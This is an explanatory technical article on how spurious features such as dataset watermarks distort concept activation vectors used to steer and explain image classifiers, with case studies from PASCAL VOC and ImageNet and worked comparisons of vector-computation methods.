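# Watermarks and other spurious confounders in concept-based steering of image classifiers

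## Concept vectors, steering and spurious features

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Between the pixels and the answer, the network represents the image as a list of numbers, called its activation. Researchers can change the answer by steering, which means editing the activation along a concept vector while the network is running, without retraining it. A concept vector, usually called a concept activation vector (CAV) in the literature, is a direction in the space of activations that should stand for something a person would recognise, such as stripes, water or a beard.

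Researchers compute a concept's direction from example images, which can also contain other features, such as a photographer's watermark. If the watermark appears mostly in the images that show the concept, the direction may partly or wholly represent the watermark. Conversely, a direction computed to remove the watermark may include features that the classifier needs.

### Spurious features, artefacts and confounders

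*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a classifier that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset where a photographer's signature appears in every waterbird picture and no others. The signature predicts the label perfectly in this dataset but has nothing to do with birds. The survey calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and uses the term "shortcut" when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Water in the background is spurious if the classifier is meant to go by the bird's body, but relevant if it is meant to go by habitat.

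Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do in nature, but the signature correlates with the label only because of how someone collected the pictures. A classifier can learn either correlation, since training rewards correct labels without specifying what makes a bird a waterbird. The signature may be easier to learn than the shape of a bill.

A spurious feature is any feature whose correlation with the label is spurious. An artefact is an image feature irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark, timestamp, ruler or plaster. In machine learning, a confounder is loosely a feature correlated with the class or with the concept of interest, so that a method can mistake one for the other. The signature fits all three definitions. In causal inference, a confounder is more strictly a common cause of two things. Here that would be the photographer, who both seeks out waterbirds and signs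 the pictures.

Some spurious features are called Clever Hans artefacts, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these from backdoors, which are trigger patterns that someone plants in training images of many classes while overwriting the images' true labels. A backdoor overrides the valid features of a class, but a Clever Hans artefact nearly always appears alongside them, so it influences the model less and is harder to detect.

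### Activations, backbones and heads

A network processes an image in layers, each of which produces an activation. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe splitting the network in two at any chosen layer. The first part maps the image to an activation, and the second, called the head, maps that activation to a class. The best layer for the split depends on the concept, because colours and edges show up in early layers and more abstract concepts, such as a plaster on the skin, show up nearer the output.

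In much recent work, researchers keep a large general-purpose network frozen as the backbone and train a small classifier on top of it as the head. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering image classifiers, uses heads of one or two layers and edits only the backbone's final activation, which has 768 numbers per image. The head receives only this activation, so no later layer of the backbone can compensate for the edit.

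The benchmark covers three backbones. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP were both trained on images paired with text, but with different training objectives (the benchmark uses the weights of SigLIP's successor, SigLIP-2). Meta's DINOv2 was trained only on unlabelled images, not on text, which matters here because many watermarks consist of words.

### The assumption that concepts are directions

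Steering along a vector presupposes that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that moving an activation further along it means more of the concept. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state it formally. An activation h is a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary,

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c,

under three conditions. The dictionary holds far more directions than h has numbers, only a few of the weights z differ from zero for any one activation, and any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The last condition is what makes steering attractive, since a change along one direction then hardly touches the others. The hypothesis is in dispute: Fel and colleagues themselves found that DINOv2's directions cluster more than it allows, and they propose that concepts occupy bounded regions of activation space instead.

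Suppose the hypothesis holds exactly for the bird classifier and an activation has only two numbers. The first is 4 if the picture has the watermark and 0 otherwise. The second is 3 if the bird has webbed feet and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that all the waterbirds in the collection have webbed feet and none of the landbirds do. Then a picture of a waterbird with the watermark has the activation (4, 3), and a picture of a landbird without it has the activation (0, 0).

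### From example images to a vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; usually cited in its 2018 conference version) introduced concept vectors with a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, which explains the predictions of an already trained network. The user gathers one set of images that show a concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random images. The network turns both sets into activations at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the side with the striped images.

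The images need not come from the network's training data, and the concept need not be one of its classes. The method can also work with few images. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that, of the concepts they tried, arms mattered most for the class "dumbbell". Zaigrajew and colleagues use 500 images per set where the data allow.

With the vector in hand, TCAV measures how the network's score for a class responds to a small step along it. If g_k(h) is the score that the rest of the network gives class k, the sensitivity for one image is

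S = ∇g_k(h) · v,

the rate at which the score rises as h moves in the direction v. The TCAV score is the fraction of images of class k for which S is positive. A score near 1 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a step towards stripes raises the zebra score on almost every zebra picture.

Kim and colleagues recognized that any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. They therefore repeat the computation, typically 500 times with new random images, and discard a concept if its TCAV scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. This guards against meaningless vectors but does little to guard against watermarks, because a watermark that recurs throughout the concept images would also produce stable scores.

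They also tried the method on text inside images. They wrote class names at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, replaced a varying share of the names with random words, and trained four networks on the results. They then used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how far it had relied on the image itself. TCAV scores for the image and caption concepts closely tracked that measure. Heat maps of important pixels did much worse. The 50 people who looked at them picked the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment did not try to remove the networks' reliance on text.

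The procedure goes wrong on the birds if the first set contains only watermarked waterbirds and the second only unwatermarked landbirds. The difference between the two averages is (4, 3), which scales to the unit vector v = (0.8, 0.6). A linear classifier that separates the sets with the widest possible margin gives the same direction, though methods for computing vectors give different directions on less tidy data. The calculation is the same whether the user had the feet or the watermark in mind.

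### Two ways to edit an activation

If a small step along v shows what a network is sensitive to, a larger step can change what it predicts. The simplest edit adds a multiple of the vector,

h′ = h + αv,

where a positive α adds the concept and a negative α takes it away. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, applied this edit to misclassified images. They computed vectors for 170 concepts, kept the 168 that a classifier could detect with at least 70% accuracy, and searched for a small combination of them that would correct the prediction. The search could not add a concept already present in the image, or add more of one than the example data contained. To test the method they trained networks on animal pictures in which one class always appeared with a particular companion feature, for instance dogs only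 in snow. The method identified the planted correlation as the cause of the error from a single misclassified image. The edit was still a means of explanation here, since the aim was to learn why the network had failed.

Anders and colleagues had already used concept vectors to repair a classifier. Their method computes a vector for an artefact and inserts a step into the network that cancels the activation's component along it. The plain version of this edit is projection, which for a vector of length 1 is

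h′ = h − (v·h)v.

The product v·h measures how far h extends along v, and the formula subtracts that amount. Projection is thus a special case of the additive edit, with α = −(v·h), which varies by image. Anders and colleagues then add back the average component along v of artefact-free images, so that a typical clean image is almost unchanged. They call it a "strong assumption" that all other concepts are perpendicular to v. They also note that an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it, which suggests that adding an artefact may be easier to model than removing one.

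Zaigrajew and colleagues chose projection for their benchmark because it does not require choosing a value of α. The additive edit needs a value for each concept, too large a value harms the classifier, and there is no agreed way to pick one when several measures are used to evaluate the same vector. However, projection can only remove a concept.

Concept vectors are now used well beyond classifiers. Pahde and colleagues list applications such as studying what the chess program AlphaZero has learned and turning a neutral face into a smiling one in a generative model.

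### Two problems that look alike

The vector (0.8, 0.6) from the bird pictures is poorly suited to two purposes, and it causes a different problem for each.

Suppose first that the user wanted webbed feet. The correct direction was (0, 1), but the watermark makes up the larger component of v. Adding 5v to a clean landbird gives (4, 3), the activation of a watermarked waterbird. The classifier will probably switch its answer to "waterbird", and the user may conclude that webbed feet drive the prediction when the watermark could account for the whole change. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector. Pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits and ties. Such clothing is at least loosely connected with the concept, but a watermark would enter the vector in the same way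 without any connection to it.

Now suppose that the user wanted to remove the watermark. The correct direction was (1, 0), and projection along it would have set the first number to zero and left the second alone. Projection along (0.8, 0.6) does three different things to three kinds of picture:

| Picture | Before | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked landbird | (4, 0) | (1.44, −1.92) |
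| Clean waterbird | (0, 3) | (−1.44, 1.92) |
| Watermarked waterbird | (4, 3) | (0, 0) |

The landbird keeps 36% of its watermark signal. The clean waterbird, which had no watermark to remove, loses 36% of the signal for its feet. The watermarked waterbird loses both signals and becomes indistinguishable from a clean landbird. A single poorly aligned vector can therefore remove both too little and too much, so a user can't simply trade one error for the other by changing the steering strength.

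Most published tests measure the second problem. Anders and colleagues build their vectors to suppress artefacts. Pahde and colleagues insert timestamps into 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset and also compute vectors for the plasters, rulers and skin markings already in it. They also compute vectors for wanted features, using synthetic bird pictures in which a single part, such as the wings, defines the class. The other parts vary at random, so no confounder accompanies the part of interest. Zaigrajew and colleagues overlay text on photographs and test whether projection restores the classifier's accuracy.

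Good results in such tests may not carry over to the first problem. Someone removing a watermark knows that it exists, and can often produce counterfactual pairs (the same image with and without the watermark) to isolate its effect on the activation. But a person building a vector for webbed feet may not know that the photographer signed the pictures. Success is also measured differently. A removal test can compare accuracy before and after the edit, whereas a test of the "webbed feet" vector has to establish which part of the vector changed the prediction, and a flipped label is not enough to show this.

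## Watermarks in image datasets and the classifiers that rely on them

The watermarked waterbirds were an invented example, but two of the most widely used image datasets have the same flaw. Researchers found it by examining classifiers that had scored well on standard tests.

### The source tag on horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs of everyday objects in 20 classes, collected automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark. About a fifth of them have a source tag, mostly in the lower left corner.

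*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on this dataset. One was an older design based on Fisher vectors, which summarise an image by the statistics of its small patches. The other was a deep network pretrained on other pictures and fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC. Both did very well on the test pictures. To find out what each relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides the score for a class among the pixels. Most of the deep network's "horse" score came from the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's came from the tag.

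A heat map of this kind is only indirect evidence, so they also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This reliance on the tag had not shown up in the test accuracy because the test pictures came from the same source and carried the same tags.

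Lapuschkin and colleagues then grouped the heat maps by similarity to avoid inspecting them one at a time. Two of the four groups for horses centred on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The same procedure showed that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes by an artefact of preprocessing, the padding added to make pictures square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue.

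Deep networks can pick up the tag too. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a VGG16, a common convolutional network, for which the tag was highly relevant to the class "horse". In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a detector trained to tell PASCAL VOC horses from ImageNet pictures highlighted the tags, along with bars, grids and fences.

### Chinese watermarks and the class "carton"

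The standard version of ImageNet, the dataset on which researchers have trained most image classifiers, has 1,000 classes. Many training pictures in the class "carton" have Chinese text across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has such text. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, correctly classifies 48% of those validation pictures, compared with 76% across all classes.

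The position of a mark affects whether a network can learn it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) documents a VGG16 that uses Chinese text in images to predict "carton". Networks are less likely to learn the timestamps and domain names on training images, because these lie in the margins that standard preprocessing crops away.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the ImageNet-W test set to measure the effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). They wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" (捷径) three times in half-transparent white across the middle of every ImageNet validation picture. Each original and its copy form a counterfactual pair, so any change in the prediction comes from the overlay. They recorded the change in accuracy over all classes and on cartons alone. Overall accuracy should fall if the overlay does harm, and carton accuracy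 should rise if the network treats the text as a sign of a carton.

Their main comparison covered 19 models, from ResNet-50 with various training recipes to large vision transformers (ViTs) pretrained on billions of images. On average the overlay cost 10.7 points of accuracy and raised accuracy on cartons by 26.7 points. No model was immune:

| Model | Pretraining or training data | Accuracy without overlay (%) | Change, all classes (points) | Change, cartons (points) |
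|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9 | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 3.6 billion Instagram images | 88.5 | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's image–text pairs | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 |

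The overall drop in accuracy mixes two effects, because an overlay can push a classifier towards "carton" but can also make the picture harder to recognise. With the overlay, ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, an increase much smaller than the 26.7 points of accuracy it lost. OpenAI's CLIP lost 4.4 points while its average "carton" probability rose by only 0.01 points, so hardly any of its loss can come from mistaking other things for cartons. The gain in accuracy on cartons is more direct evidence of a learned shortcut, but it rests on only 50 pictures, and CLIP's 12-point gain amounts to six of them.

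CLIP may have learned to rely on the watermark from its training data. Li and colleagues found carton pictures with similar text in LAION, a public collection of image–text pairs used to train some versions of CLIP.

Li and colleagues also tried other text on ResNet-50 and concluded that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content. Every text they tried raised accuracy on cartons, but the gain ranged from 4 to 40 points. Overall accuracy fell by 27 points with the text used in ImageNet-W, 12 with a Korean text, and about 6 with either the Chinese characters for the numbers one to six or the English word "shortcut". They chose the text with the largest effect for ImageNet-W, partly because it looks most like the original marks. The 27-point drop is therefore close to a worst case for ResNet-50.

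### Stock-photo marks and "granny smith"

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, came across another ImageNet watermark while testing a method for explaining image classifiers. The method changes an image by no more than a fixed amount to maximize the probability of a chosen class, and the changes show what the classifier associates with that class. When the chosen class was "granny smith", a green apple, text-like shapes kept appearing, for instance on a picture of a bell pepper.

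Almost none of the apple pictures contained ordinary text, so the researchers went through the training set by hand. Of its 1,300 Granny Smith pictures, 90 had a watermark, 53 of them from the stock-photo agency iStockphoto. When the researchers pasted the iStockphoto mark onto the test pictures, ResNet-50's precision for the class (the share of its "granny smith" predictions that were correct) fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. Its recall (the share of Granny Smith pictures it labeled correctly) fell from 93.3% to 83.3%. A version of EfficientNet-B7, a much more accurate network, lost 22 percentage points of precision and no recall.

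The iStockphoto mark appeared on only 4% of the class's images, and the networks recognised the apples well without it. The mark mainly added false positives. Accuracy over all classes also fell, from 76.0% to 62.3% for ResNet-50, but Boreiko and colleagues attribute this to the lines in the mark, which resemble features of classes such as "bow" and "safety pin".

### How many classes respond to watermarks

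Each of these discoveries concerned a single class. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) checked all 1,000 ImageNet classes in 20 pretrained networks. They took 998 ImageNet pictures and made four marked copies of each by writing a random string of seven Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters or seven digits at a random position. For each class, they then measured how well the score separates marked pictures from unmarked ones, using the AUC, which here is the probability that a random marked picture scores higher than a random unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score is unrelated to the mark.

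Chinese text gave much higher AUCs than the other scripts. The other scripts had the most effect on classes where text belongs, such as "web site" and "book jacket", while Chinese text affected classes with no connection to text, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". For some classes, the score reliably fell when Chinese text appeared. GoogLeNet was the worst case, with 285 of its 1,000 class scores sensitive to Chinese text.

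Bykov and colleagues counted classes whose scores carry information about the watermark, but the classifier may never predict many of those classes because of it. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a mark that raised the score for "broom" by a tiny amount on every picture could produce a high AUC without changing any predictions. The information still matters for steering, because a concept vector for brooms computed from the same activations could encode it.

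They also tested whether the sensitivity carries over to new tasks. They froze a DenseNet-161 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer to recognise the 256 categories of another dataset, Caltech-256. Some of the new class scores also responded to Chinese text. Removing the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the text greatly reduced this response, and removing up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. Much steering research also uses a frozen backbone and a trained head, and deleting features is a coarser method related to projection. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when fine-tuning changes the whole network.

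Li and colleagues used ImageNet-W to test two versions of a ViT-B/16 pretrained on Instagram images. When only a new last layer was trained on ImageNet, the watermark overlay lowered the model's overall accuracy by 7.8 points and raised its accuracy on cartons by 18 points. When all the weights were fine-tuned, overall accuracy fell by 5.4 points and carton accuracy rose by 24. Full fine-tuning therefore did not remove the sensitivity to the watermark, but ImageNet contains watermarked cartons, so fine-tuning on clean data might have worked better.

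### Marks in medical images

Medical images have their own artefacts, such as the plasters, rulers and skin markings in Pahde and colleagues' skin-cancer data. Bykov and colleagues cite earlier work on networks that relied on pen markings to detect skin cancer and on patient information in X-ray images to detect pneumonia. Li and colleagues cite COVID diagnosis models that performed much worse when researchers removed cues such as hospital tags.

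Some of these marks may be harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a stock-photo logo. A doctor who draws around a mole probably finds it suspicious, in which case the ink reflects a medical judgement. The ink is still an artefact for a classifier meant to assess the mole itself.

### Why classifiers learn artefacts

Training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so the weight a network gives an artefact depends on how well the artefact predicts the label and how strong a signal it produces.

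Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works this out for a simple linear classifier. Each picture has a core feature of size a, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and one or more shortcuts, such as a watermark of size b. Each feature points towards the correct label in some share of the training pictures, p for the core and ρ for the shortcut, and the features are otherwise independent of each other. If p and ρ are both below 1 and the data are unlimited, logistic regression (a standard way to train a linear classifier) gives the shortcut the weight

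w = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)) / b.

The watermark contributes its weight times its size to the decision, which equals ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)), where ρ is the fraction of pictures in which the watermark agrees with the label. This is zero when ρ is 0.5 and 2.94 when ρ is 0.95. Using the watermark helps the classifier as long as new pictures resemble the training pictures, because the bill is sometimes misleading and the watermark adds information.

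Suppose instead that both features predict the label perfectly in training. Either feature would be enough by itself, but gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The features' contributions are then proportional to a² and b², so the one with the stronger signal contributes more. In the earlier bird example, where the watermark had size 4 and the webbed feet size 3, the watermark and the feet would contribute in a ratio of 16 to 9.

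An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that deep networks, though not linear, also favour easy cues, at least early in training. Their dataset, UrbanCars, contains pictures of cars to be classified as urban or country models. The background matches the label in 95% of the training pictures. An extra object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches it in 95%. In the validation pictures, neither cue is related to the label. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the extra object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%.

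### When removing one shortcut makes another worse

The trained network was 97.6% accurate on pictures like those in its training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were. Li and colleagues then applied methods that reduce reliance on a known shortcut, including group distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight in training to the groups of pictures on which the network does worst. With labels for the background alone, this method reduced the drop from a misleading background to 4.2 points but increased the drop from a misleading object to 26.9. Li and colleagues use the term "Whac-A-Mole problem" for this pattern, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another.

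Li and colleagues report the same problem for watermarks on ImageNet, where the evidence is thinner. Altering the textures of the training pictures left the outline of the Chinese text intact, and after the last layer of ResNet-50 was retrained on them, the overlay's boost to cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, or three more pictures out of 50. Retraining on pictures with random watermarks worked much better against the watermark itself, reducing the overall loss from 25.4 points to 5.8. Their method trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and combines the layers' outputs according to the picture. It reduced the overall loss to 6.2 points and made the network less dependent on texture and background.

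Alavi's model offers an explanation. Suppose that a waterbird's bill contributes 2.94 to the decision (it agrees with the label 95% of the time), the background 3.89 (98%) and the watermark 2.20 (90%). A watermarked waterbird photographed on land then gets 2.94 + 2.20 − 3.89 = 1.25, and is classified correctly because the total is positive. If retraining removes the watermark's influence, the watermark no longer helps offset the background, so the total falls to −0.95 and the answer becomes wrong. A waterbird on land without a watermark was already misclassified, because the missing watermark counted against it and brought its total below −3. Retraining raises that total to −0.95, which is still wrong. Alavi proves that accuracy on the group of pictures with the lowest accuracy never falls as retraining covers more shortcuts, though other groups can get worse, and finds the same pattern in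 deep networks trained on synthetic and real images.

In this example, the weight on the background is the same before and after, so a larger loss from misleading backgrounds does not prove that the classifier has come to rely on them more. Accuracy can likewise fall after steering even if the concept vector is exactly right, because a projection that deleted only the watermark's term would produce the same error.

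### More recent models

The models in the ImageNet-W study date from 2022 or earlier, so its figures may not apply to current image encoders. Zaigrajew and colleagues have since adapted ImageNet-W to ten classes and found that misleading words printed on the pictures lowered accuracy with CLIP and SigLIP-2 backbones but not with DINOv2.

Work on retraining has also moved to newer architectures. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, which process an image as a series of patches called tokens. *MiMu* suggests that the remaining errors may arise partly because a single token can contain information from several shortcuts. A watermark printed across an object would be an example.

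Less is known about classifiers with a frozen backbone and a small head. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists as an open problem how to mitigate shortcuts in models pretrained on large general datasets and then adapted to a smaller task. According to the survey, most evaluations test only for shortcuts that researchers already know about.

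## How a concept vector absorbs a correlated artefact

A network's activations can contain information about a watermark even when its predictions hardly depend on the watermark. Whether a concept vector for, say, webbed feet includes that information depends on the example images and the formula used to compute the vector from them.

### The linear methods

Every method below starts from the activations h of two sets of images, one with the concept and one without. Write μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the average activations of the two sets, μ for the average over all the images, and t for the label that records whether an image shows the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues include these linear methods in their benchmark:

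| Method | Concept vector |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | μ⁺ − μ⁻ |
| Median difference | median of the concept images minus median of the others, separately for each number in the activation |
| Pattern vector | Cov(h, t) / Var(t) |
| FastCAV | average of h − μ over the concept images, which is μ⁺ − μ |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | the w that minimises the average of max(0, 1 − t(w·h + b)) plus λ‖w‖ |
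| Logistic regression | the w that minimises the average of ln(1 + exp(−t(w·h + b))), usually plus λ‖w‖ |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the unit vector u for which u·h varies most across the images |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | the first principal component of the differences (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ |
| AurA | for the j-th number in the activation, 2(AUCⱼ − 0.5), or 0 if AUCⱼ is 0.5 or less |

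The SVM and logistic regression both train a classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights as the concept vector, so the result is called a filter vector. The SVM maximises the margin around the boundary, while logistic regression maximises the probability of the correct labels. In both formulas, t is +1 or −1, b is an offset, ‖w‖ is the length of w, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on length.

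A filter comes from a regression that predicts the label from the activation. Pahde and colleagues proposed representing concepts with a pattern vector, which reverses this regression. The reversed regression predicts each number in the activation from the label, and its slopes make up the vector.

PCA ignores the labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues run it once on all the images and once on the concept images alone. LAT takes pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and estimates the direction their differences share. The benchmark uses counterfactual pairs where available and random pairs elsewhere. AurA measures how well each number in the activation separates the two sets by itself, and drops any number that tends to fall when the concept is present.

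The mean difference, the pattern vector and FastCAV are the same direction under three names. Let α be the share of images that show the concept, and let t be 1 or 0. Then Cov(h, t) works out as α(1 − α)(μ⁺ − μ⁻) and Var(t) as α(1 − α), so their ratio is exactly μ⁺ − μ⁻. For FastCAV, the overall average is μ = αμ⁺ + (1 − α)μ⁻, which gives

μ⁺ − μ = (1 − α)(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

When the sets are equal in size, this is half the mean difference. Unequal sizes change the factor of one half but not the direction. The factor does not affect steering by projection, because the vector is first scaled to length 1.

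### Where the artefact enters

Suppose that the concept shifts an activation by a vector c and the watermark shifts it by a vector a, whatever else is in the picture. An image then has the activation

h = h₀ + t c + m a + noise,

where t is 1 if the concept is present, m is 1 if the watermark is present, and the noise averages to zero in both sets. If a share p of the concept images and a share q of the others carry the watermark, the two averages are h₀ + c + p a and h₀ + q a. Subtracting one from the other gives

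μ⁺ − μ⁻ = c + (p − q) a.

The last term, the confounding term, depends on the gap between the two frequencies, not on how common the watermark is overall, so a mark on 90% of both sets cancels out. About a fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse photographs carry the source tag. If none of the comparison pictures carried it, the mean difference for "horse" would contain about a fifth of the tag's shift. Adding more photographs from the same source would not help, because the gap would stay the same.

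A feature that is rarer among the concept images has a negative gap, so the vector points away from it. If the images contain several artefacts, each adds its own term. The formula fails if the watermark's effect depends on the rest of the picture, for example when an opaque mark hides the feet.

### A worked example

An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how large the error can be. Webbed feet shift the activation by (1, 0) and a watermark shifts it by (0, 2). The watermark appears on 80% of the pictures with webbed feet and 20% of the others. The mean difference is

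(1, 0) + (0.8 − 0.2)(0, 2) = (1, 1.2),

which is 50 degrees away from the correct direction. Adding this vector to a clean picture adds the full signal for webbed feet and 60% of a watermark.

A classifier's weights depend on how much the activations vary within each set as well as on the averages. The SVM and logistic regression have no simple formula for their solutions, but a related textbook classifier, the linear discriminant, does:

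v = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the sets. If the two numbers vary independently within each set, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry of the mean difference by that number's variance.

If the noise has a variance of 0.25 on each axis, the first number has a within-set variance of 0.25. The second varies more because each set mixes watermarked and unwatermarked pictures, which adds 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64, for a total of 0.89. The discriminant is (1/0.25, 1.2/0.89), or about (4, 1.35), which is 19 degrees off the first axis. Watermarked birds without webbed feet, and web-footed birds without a watermark, make the watermark a less reliable sign of the label, so the discriminant gives it less weight. When scaled to add the full signal for webbed feet, the discriminant also adds 17% of a watermark.

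The same arithmetic gives directions for most of the other methods. The last column is the AUC for separating pictures with webbed feet from those without.

| Vector | Direction | Angle from the concept | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.92 |
| Linear discriminant | (4, 1.35) | 19° | 0.95 |
| AurA | (0.84, 0.60) | 35° | 0.93 |
| Mean difference, pattern vector, FastCAV | (1, 1.2) | 50° | 0.90 |
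| Median difference | (1, 1.68) | 59° | 0.89 |
| PCA, all images | (0.33, 0.94) | 71° | 0.86 |
| PCA, concept images only | (0, 1) | 90° | 0.80 |

The order of the methods depends on the numbers chosen. The median difference does worse than the mean difference here because the typical picture with webbed feet has a watermark and the typical one without them does not, so the median is almost what it would be if the 80% majority were everyone. If 20% of the pictures with webbed feet and none of the others had the mark, the median difference would be off by 9 degrees and the mean difference by 22.

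PCA's first component is the direction of greatest variation, which here is the watermark. Every bird in the concept images has webbed feet, so within those images alone the feet contribute no variation and the first component is the watermark itself. AurA benefits from the artificial way the example represents the feet and the watermark as separate numbers. LAT with random pairs would also pick up the watermark, since 64% of the pairs would match a watermarked concept image with an unwatermarked one.

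The discriminant's advantage disappears at both extremes. If every concept picture has the watermark and no other picture does, the watermark adds no variance within either set. The mean difference is then (1, 2) and the discriminant is (4, 8). Both point in the same direction, 63 degrees from the correct one. If the watermark is equally common in both sets, the vectors are (1, 0) and (4, 0), and both point in the correct direction.

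A few pictures that break the correlation between the watermark and the concept help little. With the watermark on 99% of the concept pictures and 1% of the others, the discriminant is still 59 degrees off, compared with 63 for the mean difference. With 50 pictures per set, there is also a 37% chance that the user's examples include no such exceptions, in which case no formula could separate the watermark from the feet.

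The same pictures also give a vector for the watermark, with webbed feet as the confounder. If half of all the pictures show webbed feet, 80% of the watermarked pictures do and 20% of the unwatermarked ones. The mean difference for the watermark is then (0.6, 2), which is 17 degrees off, compared with 50 degrees for the webbed-feet vector. The artefact has the stronger signal, so it distorts the concept's vector more than the concept distorts the artefact's. The smaller error still matters, because projecting out (0.6, 2) to remove the watermark also removes some of the signal for the feet.

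### When the unwanted feature is unrelated to the label

The filter vector has done better so far. Pahde and colleagues argue the opposite, but their theory covers a different case. They use "distractor" to mean anything in the activations that is unrelated to the concept label, including random noise and the signals of other concepts.

In their toy experiments, the concept shifts a two-number activation by (1, 0), and both sets have the same noise. One experiment adds a further source of noise along a slanted line, so that it moves both numbers together. If the line makes an angle τ with the second axis and the original noise has variance σ², the classifier's best weights are proportional to

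(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)).

With τ at 45 degrees and σ² at 0.25, the filter vector is (1, −0.67), which is 34 degrees off the concept direction. The negative weight helps classification because the added noise raises both numbers in an activation together, so subtracting part of the second from the first cancels some of the noise. But adding the filter vector to an activation would also change the second number, which the concept doesn't affect. The mean difference gives the correct direction here because the noise has the same average in both sets.

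In another experiment, Pahde and colleagues multiply the first number by 1,000. The concept's shift and the pattern vector's first entry grow by the same factor. A classifier can now make the same predictions with a thousandth of its former weight on that number, so the filter vector turns towards the other axis. Rescaling the activations beforehand prevents this, but they say that people who compute concept vectors commonly skip that step. They also found that when the two sets overlapped, the direction of an SVM's filter vector changed with the random seed, while the pattern vector kept pointing the right way.

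They then tested how such errors affect an explanation. A linear classifier with weights (1, −1) is insensitive to a concept that shifts activations by (1, 1), because the two directions are perpendicular. The pattern vector gave a sensitivity of zero for every orientation of the added noise. With the filter vector, the measured sensitivity varied with the orientation, so a user could have concluded that the concept helped or hurt the prediction when it did neither.

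The proof that the pattern vector resists noise assumes that the noise is independent of the label. Such noise has zero covariance with the label, so it drops out of the formula. A watermark correlated with the label breaks this assumption, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the pattern vector resists it. The watermark's covariance with the label, divided by the label's variance, is p − q, which is the weight of the confounding term.

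### Alignment in trained networks

To check whether the advantage holds in real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose true direction they could measure. They used their timestamped skin-cancer pictures from the ISIC2019 collection and their synthetic bird pictures, FunnyBirds, which has 500 training and 100 test pictures for each of ten classes. They also used Pediatric Bone Age, a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands that a network sorts into five age groups, and brightened 20% of the X-rays in one group.

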